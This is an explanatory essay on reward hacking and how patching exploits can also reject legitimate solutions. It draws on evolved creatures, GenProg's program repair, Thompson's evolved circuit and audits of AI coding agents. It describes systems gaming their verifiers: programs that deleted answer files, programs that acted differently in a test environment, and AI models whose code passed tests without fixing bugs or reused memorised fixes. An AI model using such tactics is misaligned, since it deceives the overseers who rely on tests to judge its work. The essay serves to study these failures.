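# Patching exploits one constraint at a time and the legitimate solutions it rules out

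## What is an exploit, and what does it mean to patch one?

Evolutionary algorithms and learning systems search for designs or behaviours that score highly on a measure their designers chose. Often the best scorer does something the designers never wanted. The usual response is to change the rules so this behaviour no longer scores well, then run the search again.

A well-known early case of an exploit dates from 1994, when Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved virtual creatures in a physics simulation. Each creature was a set of jointed blocks with a small neural network driving the joints, and evolution could alter both the body and the network. Sims wanted creatures that could travel over land, and he scored them on average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand accounts by Lehman,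 Clune and colleagues, reports that the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and moved by falling over. Some also somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further.

Falling scored well because a uniform pole of height $H$ that topples about its foot moves its centre of mass sideways by $H/2$, which over ten seconds averages $H/20$ per second. Doubling the height doubles the score, with no need for legs, timing or balance. Sims fixed this by first running the simulation with the joints unpowered and the ground frictionless, and scoring only after the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. A tall pole's initial fall therefore no longer counted. Under this rule, Sims's runs produced creatures that shuffled, crawled, inched along or hopped.

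### Search, score and verifier

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random candidates, tests each one and gives it a score, called its fitness. The best candidates survive, altered copies and crosses of them replace the rest, and the process repeats. Sims typically kept 300 creatures, let the top fifth survive, and ran 50 to 100 generations. The fitness score is the only thing that connects this process to Sims's goal of getting the creatures to walk.

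Reinforcement learning replaces breeding with trial and error. It improves a policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that the system uses to choose its actions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that receives positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. At each step the policy picks an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a reward $r_t$. The learning algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. It maximises the expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]$. Companies now use the same kind of training to teach language models to write code. Each attempt is a program, and the reward often depends on whether the program passes a set of tests.

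Fitness and reward are both scores, and "search" means optimizing either one. The verifier is the program or test suite that checks a candidate and assigns its score. Sims's verifier was a physics simulation plus a speed measurement. GenProg, an evolutionary system that repairs faulty software, used a list of tests and scored each program by how many it passed. Lehman and colleagues describe MIT Lincoln Laboratory's trial of GenProg on a broken sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

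People score a stand-in for what they want mostly because nobody can compute the real thing. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, lists the usual stand-ins: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing tests for working code. Each can go up without any improvement in what it stands for. Even locomotion has this problem. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey describe rebuilding Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000. They scored swimmers by how far the centre of mass had moved, and often got creatures that gave one shove and drifted to a halt. Other creatures started folded up and unfolded in one direction, which moved the centre of mass without any swimming. Taylor and Massey thought a careful enough score could presumably catch every unwanted behaviour, but a long list of exclusions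 would defeat the system's purpose, which was to let them name a broad goal and have evolution supply the creature.

Better algorithms have not solved this problem. In *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, Shah, Chung and colleagues (2026) rewarded simulated walkers and hoppers only for forward velocity, and the bodies bounced and scooted along the ground. Rogero cites an example from coding, a June 2026 audit by Cursor, which makes AI programming tools. An auditor model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A copied fix may work, but it doesn't show whether the model could have fixed the bug itself, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure.

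Dharna and colleagues call all of this by its common name, "reward hacking", and trace it to two overlapping sources. The score itself may be wrong, as with average speed and the falling creatures, or the score may be reasonable but the environment has a flaw. For example, some of Sims's swimmers twitched small body parts so fast that errors built up in the simulator's arithmetic and pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. The distinction suggests where to make the repair, though the boundary is fuzzy because score and environment together define the task.

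### Some notation

A little set notation helps to keep apart what a patch is meant to remove and what it does remove. Let $X$ be the set of all candidates the search could produce, such as every possible creature or every possible program. $G$ is the part of $X$ that holds the legitimate solutions: candidates that do what the designers wanted, whether or not anybody expected their form. $A_t$ holds the candidates that the setup accepts after $t$ patches, where "accepts" means that they score above whatever bar counts as success. $A_0$ is the accepted set before anyone has patched anything. An exploit is a member of $A_t$ that lies outside $G$. The part that patch number $t$ removes is

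$$P_t = A_{t-1} \setminus A_t ,$$

and the false rejections, the legitimate solutions that the patch throws out along with the exploit, are $P_t \cap G$.

Suppose the testers in the sorting example patch the exploit by requiring the output to contain exactly the numbers in the input. $P_1$ then contains the empty-list program and any others that drop or add numbers. Every correct sorter still passes, so $P_1 \cap G$ is empty. If the testers instead ban any program that ever returns an empty list, they also stop the exploit, but they reject every correct sorting program, because the correct result of sorting an empty list is an empty list.

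This example is easy because anyone can define sorting exactly. Designers usually have no such definition of $G$; if they had one, they would use it as the verifier and there would be nothing to patch. They can see the exploit, and they can see that the patch stopped it. But false rejections never appear in the results, so designers notice them only if they look for them.

A patch may also admit candidates that were previously excluded. When designers replace one score with another, candidates that did badly under the old score may do well under the new one, so $A_t$ is not always a subset of $A_{t-1}$. Some of the newly admitted candidates may be exploits.

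### Five kinds of patch

Patches differ in what they change:

- Forbid a feature. Ha (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, let a learning algorithm reshape a simulated robot's legs, but kept every dimension within 75% of its original value to keep out unrealistic designs.
- Subtract a penalty. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek that Dharna and colleagues describe, the hiders won by running away forever across an endless plain, so the designers built walls and also deducted reward for straying outside the play area.
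- Redefine the score. The tall four-legged robot in *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019) earned fitness for distance walked, because scoring speed tends to favour a quick sprint that ends in a fall.
- Repair the simulator or verifier. Sims fixed the physics code that had given free energy to his twitching swimmers.
- Vary the test conditions. Lehman and colleagues tell of neural networks that were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous and instead just alternated between eating and not eating, because food and poison always took turns; the experimenters shuffled the order.

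Forbidding a feature always imposes a hard constraint, a rule that removes or gives zero to every candidate that breaks it. Repairing a verifier can also impose one. If a test suite grades pass or fail, an added test gives zero to every program that fails it, however good the program is otherwise. Penalties, redefined scores, varied conditions and most simulator repairs keep every candidate eligible and change only its score.

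The softer patches can still do harm. In *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (2018), a team competing to make simulated human bodies run describes trying an explicit penalty for falling over. The runner became "ultra-cautious". It always reached the end of the episode, but its average speed dropped a lot. No rule forbade fast running, but running fast risks a fall, and the learning algorithm settled on a policy that avoided the risk.

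Real repairs also combine these kinds. Lehman and colleagues describe soft robots that evolved down to a few cells because the simulator took coarser time steps for small bodies. The coarse steps let the robots sink into the ground and bounce out with free energy. The fix repaired the simulator by adjusting the time step and increasing the damping on contact with the ground. It also raised the minimum body size, which banned all robots below that size, including any that didn't use the exploit.

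### The settling period and the height limit

Sims's settling period redefines the score so that movement before the body comes to rest no longer counts. He could instead have banned tall creatures by giving zero to any above some height $h$. A body just under the limit could still topple, but (somersaults aside) the fall would earn it only about $h/20$ per second, so a low enough limit would make falling worthless. The ban would also give zero to every tall creature that walks, such as something built like a giraffe, no matter how fast it moved. All such walkers are in $P_1 \cap G$.

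The settling period doesn't rule out any body shape. A tall creature with a broad enough stance stays upright while its joints are off, then walks with no loss of score. The patch does have drawbacks. A tall creature that stays up only by constant small corrections would collapse during settling and have to stand up before it could travel, which might lose it most of its score. It is still allowed to try, though, and a creature that learns to stand up and walk is welcome. Settling also takes simulation time. In *Morphological Development at the Evolutionary Timescale* (2020), the robots lie on the ground with their motors off for 9.42 seconds of each 60-second trial, or about a sixth of it, so that they can't benefit from bouncing after the initial drop.

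The height limit on Sims's creatures is hypothetical, but robotics researchers do use height rules, generally minimums that end a training run when the robot's torso sinks below a set level. These rules mainly save computing time and steady the learning, so they are not patches in the strict sense, but they give an idea of how a height limit behaves across many different bodies. Qiu, Yang and Cygan (2026), in *Reset Dependence Is Embodied*, trained controllers for 100 evolved bodies, each of which starts slightly above the ground and drops. With the cutoff at half the torso's starting height, 45 of the bodies were below it one second after release if they did nothing. Most learned to catch themselves, but for 11 bodies the runs still ended within 0.4 seconds on average, before any walking could happen. With the cutoff at 20%, a torso lying flat on the floor was still above it for the 28 shortest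 bodies, so the rule could not detect that they had fallen. Both cutoffs scale with the body's starting height, but neither tracks falling reliably. Like the score, a height rule is a stand-in for what the designers care about and can fail to match it.

Ha's limit on leg dimensions raises a harder problem, because it may rule out good designs along with bad ones. The redesigned four-legged robot averaged 5,789 points against 3,447 for the original, and most of its leg parts grew longer and thinner. The longest reached 174% of its original length, just under the 175% cap, and the thinnest shrank to 25% of its original radius, the lower limit. When a search ends this close to its limits, designs beyond them would probably score higher. Ha reports that the method may produce unrealistic designs without the limits, so some of the excluded designs are useless. Others may be better robots, but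 the scores of designs within the limits can't show which.

Repairing a system this way raises three questions. The first is how many legitimate solutions a ban removes, and whether they were better than the ones it leaves. The second is whether the patch-and-rerun cycle ever ends, with no exploits left in $A_t$ and a useful part of $G$ still there. The third is what designers can do instead when a ban removes too many good solutions or the cycle does not end, and whether they can often find a repair like Sims's settling period, which removed the advantage of falling but still allowed tall creatures to walk.

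## What happened when researchers patched evolving systems and ran them again?

A single rule change stopped Sims's creatures from scoring by falling over. Other researchers closed an exploit, ran evolution again and got a different one, and at least one group gave up. These cases are the earliest evidence on whether the cycle of patching and rerunning ends.

Most of these histories come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, who asked on the field's mailing lists for stories of evolution surprising the people who ran it. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they describe as a "greatest hits" collection. The stories are first-hand and fact-checked, so they are good evidence of what can happen after a patch, but they provide very little evidence of how often it happens. Researchers whose first patch worked had no story to send in, and some who abandoned their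 projects may not have wanted to share theirs.

Lehman and colleagues point out that authors conventionally report the final successful experiment as if it were the only one they ran, and that reviewers often punish those who do otherwise. Ordinary papers therefore don't show how many rounds of patching came first. The anecdotes about Sims's creatures and GenProg don't include the number of rounds either, only that good results "eventually" followed the patches.

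### Bugs in the physics

A physics simulator moves a body forward in small steps of time. Sims's first version used Euler's method, the simplest way of doing this, which takes the velocity at the start of a step and assumes that it holds until the end:

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + v_t\,\Delta t .$$

If the body has acceleration $a$, each time step of length $\Delta t$ misplaces it by about $\tfrac{1}{2}a\,(\Delta t)^2$. This error is negligible for slow paddling but large for a small part that reverses direction many times a second, and the twitching swimmers gained energy from it. Sims switched to a more accurate method that estimates its own error and shortens the time step when the error grows.

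Sims scored jumping by the greatest height that the lowest part of the body reached. Some creatures exploited a different fault by knocking the corners of two of their own parts together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. Sims fixed that too. Later runs produced swimmers that paddled, wagged a tail or moved like snakes, and some simple jumpers. Neither repair rules out any kind of body or movement. A creature can still beat small fins at any speed, but it gets only the push that the simulated water would give it.

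One repair was also enough in NERO, a 2005 video game in which players train robots that evolve during play. Players set up walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles, but the robots evolved a wiggle that used a little-known bug in the game engine to climb straight up the walls. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots went around the walls.

Nick Cheney and colleagues changed the damping, the time step and the minimum body size to stop the tiny soft robots described earlier from bouncing out of the ground. Only the size limit forbids a class of bodies. The new time step simulates small robots' movement more accurately. Damping takes energy out of every robot's contact with the ground, which may slow a springy gait but doesn't rule it out. Because the team made all three changes together, we can't tell which were needed. Running the system again with the damping and the new time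 step but no size limit would test whether the limit was necessary. If the vibrating robots still didn't return, the limit was excluding small robots unnecessarily. Lehman and colleagues report no such run, and a team that wanted to get on with its research had little reason to do one.

William Punch, of Michigan State University, had less luck with this kind of repair. He was working with physicists to find a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, something like the hollow cage called a buckyball. The physicists supplied a well-vetted model of the forces between the atoms, but the evolutionary search minimized the energy by putting all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to prevent this. The next run again returned very low energies, this time by breaking another physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

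The well-vetted model probably failed twice in a row because people test such models on arrangements that atoms might plausibly take up, and the search was not limited to those. Nobody knows how many more faults of this sort the model had, so the physicists may have needed one more patch or many more to get a useful result.

### Scores and tests that failed again

Peter Krcah, of Charles University in Prague, bred creatures in a different simulator to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still.

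A tall enough tower can beat a jumping creature without moving. If a 15 cm creature has its centre of gravity halfway up, a 7 cm jump raises that point to 14.5 cm. A uniform 30 cm tower already has its centre of gravity at 15 cm, and a taller tower would win by more.

Krcah therefore redefined the score as the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A motionless tower now scored almost nothing, because its foot stayed where it was. The next runs produced some extremely tall creatures whose scores were nearly ten times better. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. When Krcah watched them, he saw that instead of jumping, each one kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot into the air as it turned over.

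Both scores reward length. A uniform tower of height $H$ scored $H/2$ under the original rule. Under the new one, a pole of that height could score up to about $H$ by turning upside down, so the patch may have raised the reward for being tall. The patch also required some movement, but not the kind Krcah wanted. Sims's jumping score might have avoided the problem if it identified the lowest part afresh at each moment, because the falling head soon becomes the lowest part in a somersault and keeps the score low. It would still have rewarded the collision bug, which lifted the whole body. Lehman and colleagues end their account with the somersaults and don't report whether Krcah tried a third score or what came of it.

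Charles Ofria, also at Michigan State, was studying how populations of self-copying computer programs cope with high mutation rates. The programs could perform certain tasks on numbers that the system fed them, and the system rewarded them by running their code faster, which let them copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study resistance to harmful mutations without gains in copying speed interfering. So whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

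Copying speeds stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that his test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers, so the test recorded no improvement and they passed.

He changed the test to draw its inputs at random, from the same distribution as the normal environment. This helped, but speeds kept rising because some programs now performed the rewarded tasks only part of the time. A mutant that performs a task with probability $p$ passes one test with probability $1-p$, so half of such mutants pass when $p = 0.5$ and one in ten still passes when $p = 0.9$. The system tested programs only when they mutated, so exact copies of a mutant that passed were not tested and could keep benefiting from the task for as long as the lineage lasted.

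Ofria's next fix worked. He tracked copying speed along each line of descent and had the system remove, as it ran, any program that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Programs could no longer escape by recognising a separate test environment or by passing a single test through luck. The rule is a hard constraint, but it is difficult to fault because faster copying was what Ofria wanted to exclude. The most likely false rejection is a program that copied quickly only because it happened to get good inputs.

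### GenProg's test suites

GenProg, which evolves repairs to faulty software, has a longer record because its developers ran it for years on many programs. Weimer (2013), one of the developers, lists many of the exploits they encountered in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. One of the first programs they tried to repair was nullhttpd, a small web server with a security hole in its code for handling POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. The developers had five tests of normal behaviour, such as fetching a page. GenProg closed the hole by removing the server's ability to handle POST requests. After the developers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

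According to Weimer, adding tests also produced a better repair for the sorting program that returned an empty list. Some other exploits were not caused by missing tests. In one set of experiments, the scoring code compared each program's output with a correct answer stored in a file. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks when it had nothing to compare. The whole population benefited, including programs that had deleted nothing.

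In another project, the developers limited the processor time each program could use, to stop runaway programs. GenProg exploited the limit by producing programs that slept forever, which never reached it because a sleeping program does no computing.

Weimer also describes a fault in the link between GenProg and the tests for PHP, a programming language. When a program finishes, it returns a number that records whether it succeeded. The PHP tests and GenProg's own code used that number differently, so a program that crashed every time could count as having passed, and GenProg produced such a program as its "repair". The developers corrected the fault, and this is a rare case in which somebody measured how many apparent successes a single patch to the verifier removed. On the same set of 44 PHP bugs, the count with a passing repair fell from 28 to 20.

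Lehman and colleagues report that in all the cases they describe, changing the score or banning certain program behaviours eventually led to "debugged, improved programs". GenProg had much less success on 105 bugs in large programs. Researchers outside the GenProg team later examined its passing repairs and found correct ones for only two of the bugs. They also analysed what 110 of the passing repairs did, and 104 amounted to deleting some functionality or leaving a function early. Often the only test that touched a feature was the one that exposed the bug, so removing the feature was enough to pass.

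The researchers then ran this cycle of patching and rerunning on purpose. They repaired the faulty test code, added a test to expose each wrong repair, and restarted GenProg with the same random seeds that had led to the wrong repairs. GenProg produced 13 new repairs that passed the tests, covering two bugs, and all 13 were wrong. After the researchers added two more tests, GenProg found no repair that passed, so the cycle ended without a correct one.

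The search probably couldn't reach a correct repair, or correct repairs were so rare that it never found one. It is less likely that the new tests rejected good repairs, because the researchers wrote them to check behaviour that was clearly correct, and the developers' own fixes passed. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, measured how rare correct repairs are for two later repair systems, SPR and Prophet. For a given bug, the changes a system could try typically included at most one correct repair. Wrong repairs that passed every test were typically orders of magnitude more common.

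With those proportions, removing exploits one at a time barely helps. Suppose one correct repair and 1,000 wrong ones pass all the tests, and the search returns one at random. It has a 1 in 1,001 chance of returning the correct repair. A patch that removes only the wrong repair the developers have seen raises that chance to 1 in 1,000. A good new test usually rejects many wrong repairs at once, as the sixth nullhttpd test must have done. Real searches don't choose at random, and GenProg works differently from the systems that Long and Rinard studied, but the calculation makes it less surprising that a rerun so often turned up another exploit.

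### Which patches ended the cycle?

| History | Patches, in order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's swimmers and jumpers | More accurate motion; repaired collision code | Ended with real swimming and jumping |
| NERO's robots | Repaired game engine | Ended with robots going round walls |
| Cheney's soft robots | Damping, time step and minimum size, all together | No later exploit reported |
| Krcah's jumpers | New score | New exploit; no later round reported |
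| Ofria's programs | Random test inputs; then tracking along lineages | New exploit, then ended |
| Punch's carbon structures | Model changed to keep atoms apart | New exploit; abandoned |
| GenProg on nullhttpd | One more test | Ended with a good repair |
| GenProg on the large programs | Repaired test code and more tests, then two further tests | New exploits, then no repairs at all |

"Ended" in this table means that nobody reported another exploit. Krcah's somersaulting poles were easy to spot because their scores were absurdly high, and Ofria caught his programs because he was watching a number that was supposed to stay constant. In any of these projects, researchers could have counted an exploit as a success if it looked normal and raised the score only a little.

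Repairing the simulator worked for Sims and in NERO but not for Punch's physicists, so the kind of patch doesn't determine the outcome. How much a patch covers may matter more. A more accurate way of computing motion reduces the error for every creature, including any that might have exploited that error differently, whereas keeping carbon atoms apart rules out one impossible arrangement and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Krcah's new score was similarly narrow, a response to the tower he had seen. Ofria's final rule directly checked what he cared about, in the environment where it mattered.

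That explanation is easy to give in hindsight, which is a reason to doubt it. Randomising the inputs to Ofria's test also looked like a broad patch, because it removed the cue that all his programs relied on, but it failed. Eight histories are too few to support a rule about which patches work, and several of them were chosen because they make good stories. Punch's case also ended because his collaborators lost patience, so its ending is weak evidence about the patch.

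### The good solutions nobody looked for

None of the accounts of patching in the collection includes a check for whether the patch also rejected legitimate solutions. This hardly matters for some patches, such as Sims's more accurate calculation of motion, which probably ruled out no real swimmers. The bans are more worrying. Lehman and colleagues don't list the program behaviours that GenProg's users disallowed, but a ban on deleting files, for example, would also reject a correct program that deletes its own temporary files. A limit on processor time cuts off slow but correct programs.

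In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), GenProg's creators Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues describe a repair that a stricter verifier could easily have rejected. An attacker could knock out OpenLDAP, a directory server, with a malformed request. GenProg fixed this by deleting a faulty loop that checked very large request tags, the numbers that label different types of request. Without the loop, the server could handle tags only up to 127. OpenLDAP's developers instead kept the loop and removed some unnecessary checks that were making it fail. Comparing the two fixes would make GenProg's look wrong, but OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, so the repaired servers behave identically in practice. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues consider the developer's fix a "likely overly restrictive" standard for judging repairs. They have an obvious interest in a more generous standard, but their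 example is fair.

They also defend some repairs that remove functionality. In one trial, GenProg closed a security hole in PHP's text-replacement function but stopped it from replacing single characters. When the team replayed 12,000 past PHP requests to a web server, the share of responses that changed by even one byte was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the repair was close to harmless for that server's users. The repair would pass the same tests on a site whose pages depend on single-character replacements, but it would break those pages.

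## How can one tell an exploit from a good solution nobody expected?

GenProg's repair to OpenLDAP looked like a hack beside the developers' own fix, but the repaired server worked. Anyone who patches a search first has to judge whether the candidate that prompted the patch belongs to $G$. If it does, the patch is a false rejection from the start; otherwise, it removes at least one candidate that deserved removal.

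A surprising result usually prompts the question, but two stories collected by Lehman and colleagues suggest that surprise does little to answer it. In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. He expected a long search but got nearly perfect controllers almost at once. Babak Hodjat, who was testing a system for distributed computing, got programs that scored well even though they seemed to have too few rules to do their job. Both researchers suspected a bug. Hodjat's programs turned out to be correct, but Feldt did find a bug. His controllers applied such an enormous force that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing.

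Surprise is a good reason to investigate, then, but both exploits and new ideas cause it, and an exploit that looks normal causes none.

### Three results that looked wrong

Hodjat's task was a multiplexer, a switch that forwards one of several data inputs, with a few address inputs to select which one. With $k$ address bits there are $2^k$ data bits, so the number of possible inputs is

$$2^{\,k + 2^k},$$

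or 2,048 for three address bits and about a million for four. The experimenters ran the compact programs on every possible case, expecting to expose an error in the scoring code, and every answer was right. The explanation lay in the logic engine that ran the rules. It evaluated them in a particular order, and the programs relied on that order to do some of the work. In an engine that stops at the first rule that applies, for example, a later rule can leave out conditions that earlier rules have already dealt with.

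The obvious constraint here would have been a minimum number of rules. It would have looked justified, because the experimenters had reasons to think that fewer could not work, but it would have ruled out a set of correct programs.

In the second case, from 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover from a broken leg or motor in under two minutes. They prepared by evolving a large repertoire of gaits in simulation with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate in each of many categories. Each category was defined by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The search filled even the category in which no foot ever touched the ground, which the team had assumed would have to stay empty. The video showed that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows.

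The robot's gait uses no feet once it settles, and the simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second so that the team could measure the settled gait. A sceptic could still object that the robot's starting position would have spoiled its score without that allowance. A robot with six damaged feet might need this gait. Researchers who want a robot to walk could easily end a trial when the body turns over, or deduct points when anything but a foot touches the ground, but either rule would have removed the elbow walk or made it score badly.

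In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a point in midair. After a change to the simulator, evolution took five times as long. They watched the arm and discovered that its main motor no longer worked, so it couldn't turn directly towards distant targets. Instead, the arm turned its elbow slowly away from the target and whipped it back, and inertia swung the whole robot round a little. It repeated this until it reached the target.

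Someone who saw the whipping before discovering the dead motor might well have capped the speed of the joints, which is a sensible way to protect a real arm. The cap would probably have put distant targets out of reach for every candidate. The right fix was to repair the motor, a bug that had made the controllers' task harder and given them no advantage.

A related experiment is harder to label. Ecarlat and colleagues disabled a robot's gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push a small box around a table. The search found ways to strike the box so that it forced the fingers apart and lodged between them. This is an excellent recovery if the disabled gripper stands for a broken one, but it spoils the experiment if the aim was to learn about pushing. The arm moves the same way in both cases, so studying the movement can't show which it is.

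### Thompson's tone discriminator

Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit is a much better measured example of the same problem. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit evolved on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections and logic functions software can reset. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's cells, each linked to its four neighbours, and 1,800 bits specified the whole arrangement. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

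Telling the two waves apart would be trivial with a clock to count against, but Thompson provided no clock or external timing components. Many people thought it could not be done without them. A signal crosses one cell in a few nanoseconds, while the waves repeat every 1 or 0.1 milliseconds, which is at least tens of thousands of times longer.

Engineers normally keep a digital circuit manageable by dividing it into modules, restricting how the modules interact, and limiting feedback. They usually also make the parts advance together on the ticks of a clock, so that each gate settles at 0 or 1 before its inputs change. Thompson enforced none of these rules. He loaded each candidate onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output voltage summed over each burst, $i_t$. The score was

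$$F \propto \left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right| ,$$

where $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the bursts at 1 and 10 kHz. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ are a patch. When both equalled 1, small measurement effects gave a little credit to circuits that just copied their input to their output, and the search could not get away from them. Thompson adjusted the constants so that plain copying earned nothing. He didn't forbid it, which was fortunate, because the best circuit at generation 220 did little else.

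By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. To learn which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that held cells' outputs constant and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells were left, and some of those had no connected path through which they could affect the output. Yet holding one of them constant badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that they acted through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. The rest of the circuit was also unconventional, with many feedback loops and gates used as analogue amplifiers instead of as logic.

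The drawback is that such physical properties vary. During evolution the chip stayed within 5°C of 31.2°C, and in that range the circuit worked perfectly. Thompson then heated it to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and the output that should have stayed at 5 volts dropped to 0 for a small fraction of the time. At 23.5°C, with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, the output that should have stayed at 0 occasionally jumped to 5. The circuit can measure time only against the behaviour of its own components, which changes with temperature.

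The circuit's performance also varies with its position on the chip. When Thompson moved it to a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only in the laboratory's temperature conditions and exploited peculiarities of one chip. That is roughly right, but Thompson's measurements show that performance declined gradually and that other solutions were close by.

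### One circuit, two labels

Let $R$ be the set of conditions in which a candidate has to work, and $G(R)$ the legitimate solutions for that requirement. Adding conditions can only shrink the set:

$$R \subseteq R' \;\Rightarrow\; G(R') \subseteq G(R).$$

Thompson's circuit is a legitimate and unusually economical solution if $R$ is one corner of one chip between about 26°C and 36°C. It is an exploit if $R$ includes every chip of that model, or colder temperatures, because the test accepted a circuit that doesn't do the job. Thompson thought that it worked over the range in which it had evolved, and that no more could "reasonably be expected of it".

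Engineers sometimes want a narrow range. The engineering magazine Tech Briefs describes a plan to cover a very wide temperature range with several evolved circuits, each covering a small part of it. A logic gate evolved for 27°C gave a false response that grew as the temperature rose to 180°C, so a second gate was evolved for 180°C. Under that plan, the first gate's failure at 180°C is not a fault. It helps to write $R$ down before looking at the candidate, because afterwards it is easy to choose a range that supports the verdict one already prefers.

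Thompson wanted candidates to work across a wide range of conditions, and in 1997 he proposed testing each one on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) presented a strategy for evolving robustness to suit the particular task, circuit and hardware. They also evolved a robot controller with and without the orthodox design rules, and reported that the unconstrained version used hardware capabilities that the rules would have left unused.

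The multi-chip test followed in Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*. According to a student summary by Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, each candidate ran on four chips at once and received the score of its worst chip:

$$F = \min_{c=1,\dots,4} E_c ,$$

where $E_c$ measures how well the circuit separated the tones on chip $c$, less a deduction for an unsteady output. The minimum matters. Under an average, a circuit that was perfect on three chips and useless on the fourth would keep three quarters of the marks, whereas here it gets almost none. This time a clock was available, and evolution could vary whether each cell used it. The resulting circuit worked almost perfectly and tolerated changes in temperature, although nobody could explain exactly how it worked.

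Restoring the old design rules might also have produced a circuit that tolerated heat, but it would have ruled out every circuit of this unconventional kind, including the one that met the wider requirement.

### An attacker that kept fixing the bug

Software offers a known good answer to compare with, which Thompson lacked. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) used such answers to audit the tests that grade AI-written code. The main sample was 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. Each task comes with a reference fix, the one the project adopted. Rajan defines an exploit as a code change that passes the task's tests but behaves differently from the reference fix.

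A language model acting as the attacker received the bug report, the relevant tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, with instructions to write changes that passed the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran the attempts the model was more confident in and applied two checks to those that passed the tests. The first compared their text with the reference fix, ignoring spacing and comments. For the second, another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran the script twice on the reference fix, dropped any input whose result differed between the two runs, and then ran the script on the attacker's version.

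Some of the exploits are indisputable, such as one that set certain security variables only for the exact file names in the test. But on three of the 14 tasks where Claude Sonnet 4 had seemed to exploit the tests, its only passing "exploit" was the reference fix itself. Removing those three lowered the share of tasks with an exploit from 28.6% to 22.4%.

The effect was much larger when Rajan hid the reference fix from a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Over three runs, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were the reference fix, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when the attacker could see the excerpt and so knew what to avoid. The model sometimes labelled its own attempt as the true fix. Rajan attributes the result to bugs that need only a small correction, where the shortest change that passes the tests is the correction. Rajan acknowledges that the model may also have memorised fixes from a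 public benchmark, but calling the code an exploit would still be wrong, because the code is correct however the model produced it. A team that wrote a new test to reject each of the attacker's successes would have been trying to reject the correct answer almost a third of the time.

A change that differs from the reference fix isn't necessarily wrong, either. For the first attacker, 22.4% of tasks had an exploit if any difference counted, 16.3% if a person reading the code had to call it a hack, and 8.2% if the difference had to appear on an input the bug report mentioned.

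Rajan also checked 873 changes from the data used to train a coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. All of them had passed their tests, but 169 gave a different answer from the reference fix on a case that the bug report described. A model reviewed these 169 and judged 60 wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. The harmless differences included output in another order or format, and in 15 cases the agent had followed the bug report more closely than the reference fix did. A second model, without access to the first review, confirmed 56 of the 60 and judged 32 others wrong. No person labelled any of these cases, so the counts are rough, but treating all 169 as exploits would have rejected many good changes.

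### Checks that help, and where they fail

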